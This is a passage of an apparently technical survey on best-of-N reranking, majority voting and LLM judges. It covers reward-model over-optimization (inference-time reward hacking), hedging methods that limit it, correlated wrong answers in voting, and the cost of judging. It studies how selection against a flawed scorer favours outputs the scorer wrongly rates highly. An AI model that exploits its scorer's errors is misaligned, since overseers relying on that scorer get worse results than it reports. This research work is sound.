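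Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the same problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings of thousands of responses would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, selected responses with the proxies, and scored those responses with the gold model. As N grew, the gold score of the selected response rose and then fell.

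They plotted the gold score against the distance between the model's original distribution of responses and the distribution after selection. Their measure of distance was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the responses that selection returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each one. For reranking, it is

log N − (N − 1)/N,

using natural logarithms. To derive it, order all possible responses by score and let u be a response's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A random response is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of N falls below u with probability u^N, so reranking multiplies the likelihood of a response at position u by Nu^(N−1). The logarithm of this factor is log N + (N − 1) log u, and the average of log u for the winner is −1/N, which gives the formula.

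The formula is exact if no two responses have the same score. If many share a score, it is an upper bound. For example, a scorer that gave every response the same score would leave the distribution unchanged, so the divergence would be zero. The divergence given by the formula grows slowly, from 1.40 at N = 10 to 3.62 at N = 100 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. Voting also moves the output away from the model's distribution, but only as far as the model's most common answer.

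With d as the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the change in gold score as

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants estimated for each proxy. The term αd is the gain from selecting higher scores, and βd² is the loss from exploiting the proxy's errors. The loss grows faster, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

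If the peak came at N = 100, the formula would give 86% of the maximum gain at N = 10, 92% at N = 1,000 and 74% at N = 10,000. The whole gain would disappear only at about five million samples, whereas in the example with rare errors it is gone by 69. How quickly quality falls therefore depends on the scorer's errors, and a curve fitted to one scorer may not describe another.

### Why the best N is finite

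Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed the decline using two quantities. The first is ε², the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary responses from the generator. The second is a coverage coefficient C, which compares the generator with a better target distribution. C is the average, over responses drawn from the target, of how many times more likely each response is under the target than under the generator. It is different from pass@N, which is also called coverage. If the target is the generator restricted to correct responses, C is 1/p, where p is the fraction of the generator's responses that are correct, so C is 2 when p is 50% and 20 when p is 5%.

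For true rewards and scores between 0 and 1, they prove that reranking falls short of the target's average reward by at most a constant multiple of

C log(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²),

once N is large enough relative to C. The first term shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because reranking increasingly returns responses on which the scorer is wrong.

The second term comes from a limit on how much reranking can favour any response. The factor Nu^(N−1) is at most N and averages 1 over ordinary responses, so its square averages at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on selected responses is at most √N times the root-mean-square error on ordinary ones. In the example with rare errors, ε² is about 0.01, so the term is 0.32 at N = 10 and 1 at N = 100. The actual chance of returning a rare error is lower, at 0.10 and 0.63 respectively.

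Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows in proportion to √(Nε²), apart from logarithmic factors. These cases show that reranking can get worse with more samples, which an upper bound alone wouldn't prove. Even with the best N, their bound on the loss from reranking is on the order of (Cε²)^(1/3), while the best bound any method could guarantee is on the order of (Cε²)^(1/2). If Cε² were 0.001, these bounds would be 0.10 and 0.03, ignoring constants.

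This gap largely disappears when responses are either right or wrong, as in most of the mathematics experiments. Reranking with a well-chosen N is then close to the best possible method. Choosing N is hard in practice because the best value can differ between questions and a developer usually doesn't know the scorer's error on each one.

### The reply on win rates

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question how success is measured. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. For dialogue or creative writing, developers usually have comparisons between responses, and a numerical "true reward" may have no clear meaning. Also, doubling every score changes the squared error, even though reranking still returns the same response.

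They therefore measure the win rate, which is how often the returned response beats an ordinary one from the same model, with ties counting as half. They measure the scorer's error, ε, by how often it disagrees with the true preference on a random pair of responses. By these measures, reranking with the right N is as good as any method can be, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The two results differ because a win rate doesn't measure the size of a win. The earlier proof that reranking is suboptimal depends on rare responses with a very high true reward. Missing one of them can greatly reduce the average reward while hardly changing the win rate. For right-or-wrong answers, the two measures differ by at most a constant factor, so the difference between the results matters mainly for open-ended tasks.

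Both papers find that too large an N can hurt. Sriraman and Block bound the loss in win rate, up to a constant factor, by two terms. The first, Nε log(1/ε), grows with N. The second is the part of the target distribution that N samples don't cover, measured as the total probability it gives to responses in excess of N/log(1/ε) times the generator's probability. When the target is the generator's correct responses, the second term is zero once N reaches log(1/ε)/p. In the example with rare errors, that happens at nine samples, close to the true optimum of six.

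### Rules that limit the top score's advantage

Several methods reduce over-optimization by not always returning the highest-scoring response. Sriraman and Block suggest choosing a number M and returning a random response from the top N/M. However large N is, no response can become more than about M times as likely as in a single sample. With M = 2, accuracy in the example approaches 98% as N grows, because only one in fifty of the top half is a rare error. With M = 10, it approaches 90%. With M = 100, it approaches zero, because the rare errors fill the top 1%. A developer still has to tune M, but can then increase N safely. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary reranking to remain the usual choice when a developer doesn't need that guarantee.

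The method that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, gives more weight to higher scores but limits the advantage:

1. Score N responses and choose a setting β above 0.
2. Find the cutoff c for which the average of max(0, score − c) over the pool equals β.
3. Give each response the weight max(0, score − c)/β.
4. Go through the responses in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If the program accepts none, it returns a fresh response.

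A smaller β brings the method closer to ordinary reranking, while a larger one spreads the choice over more responses. For any fixed β, the method has a proven guarantee that doesn't weaken as N grows. With the best β, this guarantee matches the limit that applies to every method. Accuracy can still fall somewhat as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this kind of restraint hedging. They study soft selection, which picks a response with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every response has the same chance, and as λ grows, the method approaches reranking. For a pool with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the rules aim for these probabilities:

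| Rule | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice from the top half | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Pessimistic weights, β = 0.05 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Pessimistic weights, β = 0.2 | 54% | 42% | 4% | 0% |
| Soft selection, λ = 10 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 0% |

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many samples, and reranks them. It closely approximates the best theoretical trade-off between score and KL divergence. But the score is still a proxy, so this method can over-optimize it if the average number of samples is too high.

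The tuning procedure HedgeTune looks for the setting beyond which more selection stops improving true quality. For soft selection, this is the point where higher scores no longer correlate with higher true rewards among the responses it tends to select. Finding it requires some true rewards, from people or from a better but more expensive judge. Another approach, Best-of-Majority, uses the vote to limit which responses the scorer can select.

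Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as selection becomes stronger, average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They call over-optimization inevitable, but the theorem also allows steady improvement, steady decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

The theorem is also too broad as stated, since it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose responses are ranked from highest to lowest score, and the top 0.01% are correct, the next 1% wrong, the next 50% correct and the rest wrong. Reranking accuracy rises to 93% at six samples, falls to about 5% at 450, and climbs back to 63% at 10,000. For reranking, the claim holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. If it changes direction more than once, a tuning method that assumes a single peak could stop in the wrong place.

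Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only at the top of its range. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft selection achieved a true reward 10% higher than reranking did, even when the proxy was wrong on just the top 5% of responses. This shows that the method can work on an error the researchers built in. In a more realistic test, they trained 44-million-parameter proxies on preferences from a larger gold model. With some of these proxies, the true reward rose and then fell, but the tuned methods kept it near its peak.

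### Four reward models at 8,192 samples

Huang and colleagues compared reranking with their pessimistic method using four reward models, four main generators and three benchmarks. One generator skipped MATH, which left 44 combinations. They generated about 20,000 responses per problem and repeatedly drew smaller pools from them. On GSM8K, accuracy after reranking 8,192 responses changed as follows relative to a single response:

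| Generator | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

These are relative changes, so −12.1% means that accuracy dropped by about an eighth. Reranking was worse than a single response in 9 of the 44 combinations, all of which used OASST, the smallest scorer. Two of the nine differences were smaller than their reported errors. With the other three scorers, reranking 8,192 responses always beat a single response, although in some cases accuracy may have peaked with fewer responses and then partly declined.

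The pessimistic method did better than reranking in 28 combinations and worse in 15, with one tie. It did better in 20 of the 22 combinations that used the two smaller scorers, but with the two larger ones it did better in 8 and worse in 14. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because that method used the best β for each combination while reranking had to use all 8,192 samples. Huang and colleagues found that reranking with a tuned N performed about as well as the pessimistic method, which is what their theory predicts for right-or-wrong answers.

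### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Scorers can fail on responses unlike their training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) therefore lowers the scores of such responses using a second, smaller network, trained on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. Its predictions should be close for familiar responses and poor for unusual ones. The method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score and returns the response with the highest result.

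They trained the predictor on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's responses to the GSM8K training questions, then tested pools of up to 512 responses with OASST as the reward model. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
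| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution reduced the fall in accuracy from 7.7 points to 1.5. Yu and colleagues' table shows this remaining fall, although they describe caution's accuracy as rising steadily with N. The 15.5% improvement they report over the reward model is relative, and it compares caution's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the difference is 9.6 percentage points, or about 13%.

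One GSM8K question shows how the penalty works. In it, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. One wrong solution used half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's. The reward model ranked this long, detailed solution first among 1,000, but it fell to 996th once the caution penalty was applied. The solution also lacked the required answer format, which Yu and colleagues consider a likely reason for the large penalty.

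Formatting may therefore explain part of the gain. The best MATH-500 accuracy here is 13.6%, but Bay and Yearick measured 27% for a single response from a smaller Llama model. Many of the difficult reasoning tasks in BigBench-Hard list answer options, so an accuracy of 1.7% suggests that many of the selected responses had no readable answer. On both benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward model's score. The main comparison leaves out majority voting, which also favours typical responses, so it doesn't show whether caution would beat voting.

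### A test with robot movements

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested reranking on a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the system sampled up to 75 short sequences of movements, used a simulator to predict the result of each, and carried out the one with the best combined score for progress and safety. The researchers could add known errors to the simulator and compare its predictions with the actual results.

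Across 60 tasks and three kinds of error, the share of attempts that finished safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. With an accurate simulator, it rose to 49.8%. Khattar and colleagues also picked out groups of tasks where safe completion clearly declined as candidates were added. In one group, it fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. In another, which involved handing over a soda, it fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, but both figures come from only ten attempts each.

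A direct test of the cause applied the same rule to the first N of 75 saved candidates at each decision. The rule chose only among movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, but it chose an actually unsafe one at 95 decisions with N = 5 and at 161 with N = 75. A stricter safety filter based on the same predictions couldn't have removed these movements, since the simulator had predicted no violation.

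Soft selection at N = 75 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with one kind of error, from 47.8% to 52.2% with another and from 44.5% to 45.8% with the third. Khattar and colleagues tried four strengths of soft selection and highlighted a different one for each error, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated. Two of the results exceed the 49.8% from always taking the top score with an accurate simulator. With 600 attempts per setting, that difference could be chance, but even the accurate simulator scored only the next few steps, so its score was also a proxy for completing the task.

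### How often accuracy fell

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | One 6B verifier on GSM8K | Rise to 400 samples, then decline |
| Brown and colleagues | ArmoRM on MATH, 100 to 10,000 samples | Plateau |
| Huang and colleagues | 44 combinations, 1 and 8,192 samples | Lower in 9, higher in 35 |
| Yu and colleagues | OASST on three benchmarks, up to 512 samples | Decline from the peak in all 3 |
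| Yu and colleagues | Two small Skywork reward models on GSM8K | Decline from the peak in both |
| Khattar and colleagues | 60 robot tasks combined, 1 and 75 candidates | Higher at 75 |

These results don't give a general rate of over-optimization. Comparing a single response with the largest pool misses any decline that ends above the starting point, while measuring from the peak counts even a small decline. The researchers also chose some settings because they expected a decline. Yu and colleagues, for example, focused on OASST partly because it was useful for demonstrating reward hacking.

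All nine harmful combinations in Huang and colleagues' experiments also involve OASST, so the two papers provide less independent evidence than they appear to. Researchers have measured declines on language tasks mostly with small or early reward models.

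## When most samples share the same wrong answer

Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is so common that the correct one can't outnumber it, even with more samples. Reranking, by contrast, can fail when the reward model overrates a single response.

### Independent samples can agree on a mistake

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer X to a question 60% of the time, the correct answer 25% of the time and various other answers 15% of the time. Out of 64 samples, about 38 will give X and 16 the correct answer. The samples are still independent, because no response affects any other. They agree because they all come from the same uneven distribution, like rolls of a loaded die. Two different models have different distributions, so they tend to agree on a mistake only if it is likely under both, perhaps because they learned from similar data.

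Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether drawing samples from the same distribution is enough to explain wrong majorities in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They measured how many samples gave the most common answer when that answer was wrong, as a share of all samples in the set. They then simulated the votes as independent draws, using answer probabilities estimated from other runs on the same question.

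For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both AIME problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions. For three GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. A simpler simulation that spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers reproduced only 34% to 55%. Most of the agreement therefore comes from particular wrong answers being likely on particular questions.

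The shortfall with GPT-4.1 may arise because its samples came from 53 people on a graduate course who each wrote their own prompts, so the answer probabilities could differ from run to run. A simulation that allowed for such differences produced more than enough agreement on AIME. The open-weight models were all sampled with one fixed procedure, so the preprint can't separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure. It also doesn't explain why a model gives a wrong answer such a high probability.

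### How many independent votes a correlated vote is worth

If votes tend to be right or wrong together, n of them carry less information than n independent votes. The effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two votes, with each vote coded as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Bay and Yearick credit the formula to the survey statistician Kish. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives it from the variance of the vote count. If every vote is correct with probability p, each vote contributes p(1 − p) to the variance and each ordered pair of votes contributes ρp(1 − p). The variance of the share of correct votes is then p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent votes it would be p(1 − p)/m, and setting the two equal gives m = n_eff.

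Nine different judge models had an average error correlation of about 0.39. Nine such votes are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of votes with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The formula assumes that all voters are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. Using it to predict the accuracy of a vote also requires a strict majority and a vote count that roughly follows a normal distribution. These last conditions can fail badly for repeated samples from one model. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on the easy half of a set of two-answer questions and a 30% chance on the hard half. Samples on the same question are independent, but across the whole set their errors have a correlation of 0.375, because one wrong response makes it more likely that the question is hard. The formula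 gives a ceiling of 2.7 effective votes, and the normal approximation then predicts 63% accuracy. As the number of samples grows, the vote's actual accuracy approaches 50%, below the 60% accuracy of a single sample, because the vote gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong.

A correlation that pools all questions therefore measures differences in difficulty as well as any real dependence between samples. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) found a pooled correlation of 0.66 among GPT-4o-mini's answers to 190 difficult MATH-500 problems. A majority of 17 samples was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 64.1% for one sample. By the formula, the 17 samples were equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, but the result would be the same if the samples were independent and the model's most common answer was wrong on about a third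 of the problems. Bay and Yearick describe a case where each problem's success rate hardly varied between random seeds, with a correlation of about 0.0007, and voting still levelled off at 45%.

### Different models that make the same mistake

When votes come from different models, their errors on a single question can be correlated, because two models can share a misconception. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. If the hidden variables that determine their errors have a moderate correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and at a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. Each time, a user would see unanimous agreement. These hidden correlations aren't the ρ in the formula above, so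 they can't be used to calculate an effective sample size.

In the October 2026 preprint *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested voting across 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Each model answered once, at temperature 0. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together.

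That conclusion is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 0.746, so the vote scored almost ten points above their average and beat 11 of the 15. It lost to the best model partly because it gave equal weight to models that scored below 0.6. The 87% figure may also overstate how similar the mistakes are. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would already average 67%. A few of the hardest questions were also unfair because they depended on documents the models hadn't seen or on court rulings from after their training.

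Manrique and colleagues also found that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guessers would reach 98.7%. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, found a similar effect of chance in five models that they trained from the same starting model on geometry problems. They measured the share of problems that a model solved at least 10% of the time. Picking the best of the five for each problem seemed to raise this share by 11.3 percentage points over the best single model. But when they shuffled the recorded results among the five models, chance alone produced 9.6 of those points. Voting across the five gave no detectable improvement.

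### Voting on hard science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often a vote does worse than a single response on GPQA-Diamond. It drew 64 samples per question from two small models without special reasoning training, then compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of one sample.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the vote did worse | 56.6% | 65.7% |
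| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised average accuracy, because a few large gains outweighed many small losses. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each of three questions correctly and a 60% chance on a fourth. If voting picks the wrong answer to the first three and the right answer to the fourth, it lowers accuracy on three of the four questions, but average accuracy rises from 22.5% to 25%. The share of questions on which voting does worse is therefore a poor measure of its overall effect.

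Bahuguna also tested whether signals from the samples, starting with how much they agreed, could predict when a vote would be wrong. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was correct on only 52.5% of the questions. Llama's was correct on 28.6%, slightly less than the 30.4% for questions on which fewer than half of its samples agreed.

A rule based on agreement didn't improve accuracy either. It drew eight samples, returned their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise took a vote over 64. Qwen scored 36.8% with this rule and 36.9% when it always used 64 samples. The rule had little chance of doing better, because when six of the first eight samples agree, a larger vote will usually choose the same answer. It mostly saves samples. The low accuracy at high agreement is better evidence that agreement is a poor way to detect wrong answers.

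The second signal was entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities were over possible next tokens. Bahuguna averaged it over each response and stopped at four samples if the average was low. This made almost no difference to accuracy. Only one of the roughly 600 tokens in each average was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the wording was.

Looking only at the answer token didn't solve the problem. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen option was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than any other. Across the benchmark, correct answers were slightly more likely to have a very large margin over the next most probable option, but among samples for the same question, the margin did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers.

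The evidence comes from two small models and one benchmark, and Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. GPQA's wrong options are also meant to be plausible. The workshop reviewers who accepted the first version of the paper didn't see the later analysis of answer tokens. The problem also appears in larger models. Bahuguna cites results for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered financial questions correctly about 90% of the time. In 60% of their errors, the model gave the same answer to at least 80% of the reworded versions of the question, though this measures consistency under rewording rather than agreement among repeated samples.

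### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Models trained to reason at length make fewer errors, but voting may have more trouble correcting the errors that remain. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on and off. The weights and the other sampling settings stayed the same, so differences in training can't explain the results. The September 2026 preprint also includes four other models, which brings it to eight model settings and 74,944 samples, with eight samples per setting for each of 1,171 problems.

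The collision index measures how similar the wrong answers to a problem are. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The index is the chance that two different wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. For example, if five samples give the wrong answers 7, 7, 7, 9 and 4, the index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. If all five gave 7, it would be 1. Althoubi averaged the index over problems with at least two wrong samples.

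| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten increases would be about 0.001. But the comparisons aren't fully independent, since they reuse two models and the same problems. Only six of the ten increases are individually clearly distinguishable from zero.

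Reasoning also changes which problems the index covers. The index requires at least two wrong samples per problem, so it covers fewer problems for a model that makes fewer errors, and these may be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes produced at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.124. The tenth, AMC with the 32B model, had only seven such problems, so its large increase in the table is weak evidence.

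On MATH-500, the 8B model also gave fewer different answers with reasoning (339) than without it (522). Some of that drop would happen anyway, because a model that makes fewer errors produces fewer different wrong answers. The collision index is better evidence because it uses only wrong samples.

Althoubi suggests that this concentration of errors explains why agreement failed as a warning in Bahuguna's experiment. But Bahuguna's models weren't reasoning models, so reasoning can't have caused that failure. How well agreement works as a warning also depends on the benchmark. On MATH-500, it separated the Qwen3 models' right and wrong answers well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 to 0.96. On GPQA-Diamond, the area ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 across the eight model settings.

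### Why the cost to voting nearly cancels

On MATH-500, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%, both for the four reasoning settings and for the other four. The reasoning settings gained fewer points on average (1.1, compared with 3.5 for the others), but they had much less room to improve because they already scored about 95% to 96% with one sample. These results therefore don't show that voting is less useful for reasoning models, as their more similar errors would suggest.

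Reasoning leaves fewer problems on which most samples are wrong, but voting may recover a smaller share of them. When fewer than half of the samples were correct, the vote still found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others. This difference fits the idea that concentrated errors hurt voting, but it could be due to chance. With reasoning, the average share of such problems fell from 36.9% to 13.6% for the Qwen3 models. On AIME, it fell from 80% to 17% for the 8B model.

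The cancellation is only approximate. An average gain of 1.1 points on MATH-500 is about five or six problems, so the close match between the two groups is partly luck. On the other four benchmarks combined, the reasoning models gained 16.3% of the available accuracy and the other models gained 9.1%. The balance could also change with pools larger than eight samples.

Althoubi then tested whether a model's signs of confidence could improve the vote. These included token probabilities, response length, hedging words such as "maybe", and the model's assessment of its own answer. Seven ways of weighting the votes, each tried on eight model settings and five benchmarks, gave 280 tests. No weighting beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Even before correction, only five tests had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

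The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. If five samples give a wrong answer and three give the right one, the three need an average weight more than 67% higher than the five to win. When the two votes differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Weighting may therefore have a small benefit, but these tests couldn't detect one. They also didn't cover methods that discard low-confidence samples before counting.

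### Would a reward model have rescued these cases?

Neither Bahuguna nor Althoubi reports testing reranking. Bahuguna suggests trained verifiers as the next step, and Althoubi lists an external reward model as a paid baseline but gives no result for it. Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus can't provide the needed improvement, but they tested only a plain majority vote.

In principle, reranking can still choose the correct answer in these cases. In the earlier example, 60% of samples give the wrong answer X and 25% are correct. If correct responses are nine times as likely as wrong ones to reach the highest scores, reranking's accuracy approaches 75% as the number of samples grows. But the reward model has to distinguish X from the correct answer. If it rejects every other wrong answer but scores X the same as the correct one, reranking returns the correct answer only 0.25/0.85,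 or 29%, of the time. A reward model trained on data similar to the generator's may also score X highly.

The closest evidence comes from the Qwen team's 72B outcome reward model, which beat voting by a large margin on MMLU science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model closely related to the one Bahuguna tested. To gain that lead, it must have picked the correct answer over a wrong majority many times. But it did worse than voting when a stronger model answered the same questions, and GPQA-Diamond is considerably harder than MMLU.

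Shu shows that the result depends heavily on the scorer's accuracy on the disputed questions. In the experiment, a verdict from another model replaced one of seven votes, which can change the result only when the margin is one vote. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the verifier, accuracy on these close votes rose by 24.2 points. With the roles reversed, it fell by 11.2 points. In a small coding test, a verifier that was right 87% of the time overall was right on only 5 of 14 close votes, and accuracy on those votes fell by 24.5 points.

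These figures come from an artificial setup that used the answer key to label every vote as right or wrong. When Shu counted votes for the actual answers instead, the 11.2-point loss shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Close votes are also easier to overturn than the large wrong majorities in Bahuguna's data, where replacing one vote would not change the result. To get those questions right, a reward model would have to score a correct minority response above dozens of samples that share the same wrong answer.

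## Judges and self-evaluation compared with counting

A judge needs evidence that a vote doesn't use to overturn a wrong majority. It can look for that evidence in the reasoning, which majority voting discards once a program has extracted the answers. But the judge has to read that reasoning and may write a long critique of it, which takes computation that could be used to generate more samples for a larger vote.

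### How a judge selects

*Mid-Harness* (2026) distinguishes three verification formats. In pointwise verification, the judge scores each response on its own, as in ordinary reranking. In pairwise verification, the judge compares two responses at a time, and the program combines the results, for example into a win rate. In listwise verification, the judge reads all the responses and picks one. In every format, the judge can give its verdict immediately or write a critique first. The program can also sample several critiques and average their verdicts.

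The formats need very different numbers of calls to the judge:

| Format | Calls for N responses | Calls for 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, V critiques of each response | NV | 64V |
| Pairwise, every pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 2,016 |
| Pairwise, knockout | N − 1 | 63, in six rounds |
| Listwise, knockout in groups of 16 | about N/15 | 5, in two rounds |

Pointwise judging, in which a judge scores one solution at a time, is the simplest method but often the least accurate. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *V1* that such a judge has no fixed scale, so it gives high scores to wrong solutions that look plausible. On 500 pairs of programming solutions, *OpenDeepThink* (2026) measured 86% accuracy for pairwise judgments and 59% for pointwise ones. The pointwise judge recognized most correct solutions but often failed to reject wrong ones.

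Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation. A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons, but its result depends on the draw, as *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) notes, and one wrong verdict can eliminate the only correct response. Singh and colleagues instead give every response a minimum number of opponents, then use the remaining comparisons to pair responses with similar records. Their judge rates both responses from 1 to 10, and a win counts in proportion to the difference, so 9 against 3 counts six times as much as 6 against 5. With 16 responses, they use 16 to 48 comparisons instead of 120. They report accuracy up to 10% higher than with pointwise scores.

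*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) tested listwise judging with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that wrote solutions to 256 contest problems and then judged them. With 64 solutions per problem, voting scored 68.4%, pointwise judging 69.1% and listwise judging 72.1%. Running the listwise judge eight times and voting on its choices raised this to 73.4%, still below the coverage of 85.2%. Judging solutions in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 always scored between 72.1% and 72.6%, so larger groups needed fewer judging calls without a visible loss of accuracy.

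### Why equal N favours the judge

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure cost with a simple formula. If a system generates S solutions and V critiques of each, and a critique is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

S(1 + λV).

With λ = 2 and V = 32, each judged solution takes as much computation as 65 unjudged ones, so eight judged solutions take as much as a vote over 520. Comparing the two methods at N = 8 therefore gives the judge 65 times as much computation as the vote.

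Leaving a judge's computation out of the comparison can reverse the result. Singhi and colleagues found that their judge matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but needed eight times as much computation as voting once they counted its critiques.

Their formula still leaves out the text a judge reads. Mirzaei (2026) found in *Sample More, Reflect Less* that choosing from a list of eight solutions required 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for every token generated, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. A judge also adds delay, because it can't start until the solutions are finished.

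Reward models that output only a score, with no written critique, avoid most of this computation. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) recommends them when computation is limited, because the tokens used for critiques could instead be used to generate more candidates.

### Choosing from the same eight samples

Mirzaei compared self-evaluation with majority voting on the same samples. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each of 150 GSM8K and 150 MATH-500 questions. The same model then received all eight of its solutions to a question in one prompt and picked the one it judged most likely to be correct. Majority voting chose the most common answer among the same eight.

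*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) provides useful terms for comparing judges and self-evaluation with majority voting. An *override* replaces the majority answer with a different one. It is a *rescue* if it changes a wrong answer to a right one and a *regression* if it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Replacing one wrong answer with another is neither. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of questions.

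The rescues and regressions below follow from the percentages that Mirzaei reports for cases where the judge and the count disagreed.

| Benchmark | Model | Judge | Count | Difference in points (95% interval) | Overrides | Rescues | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
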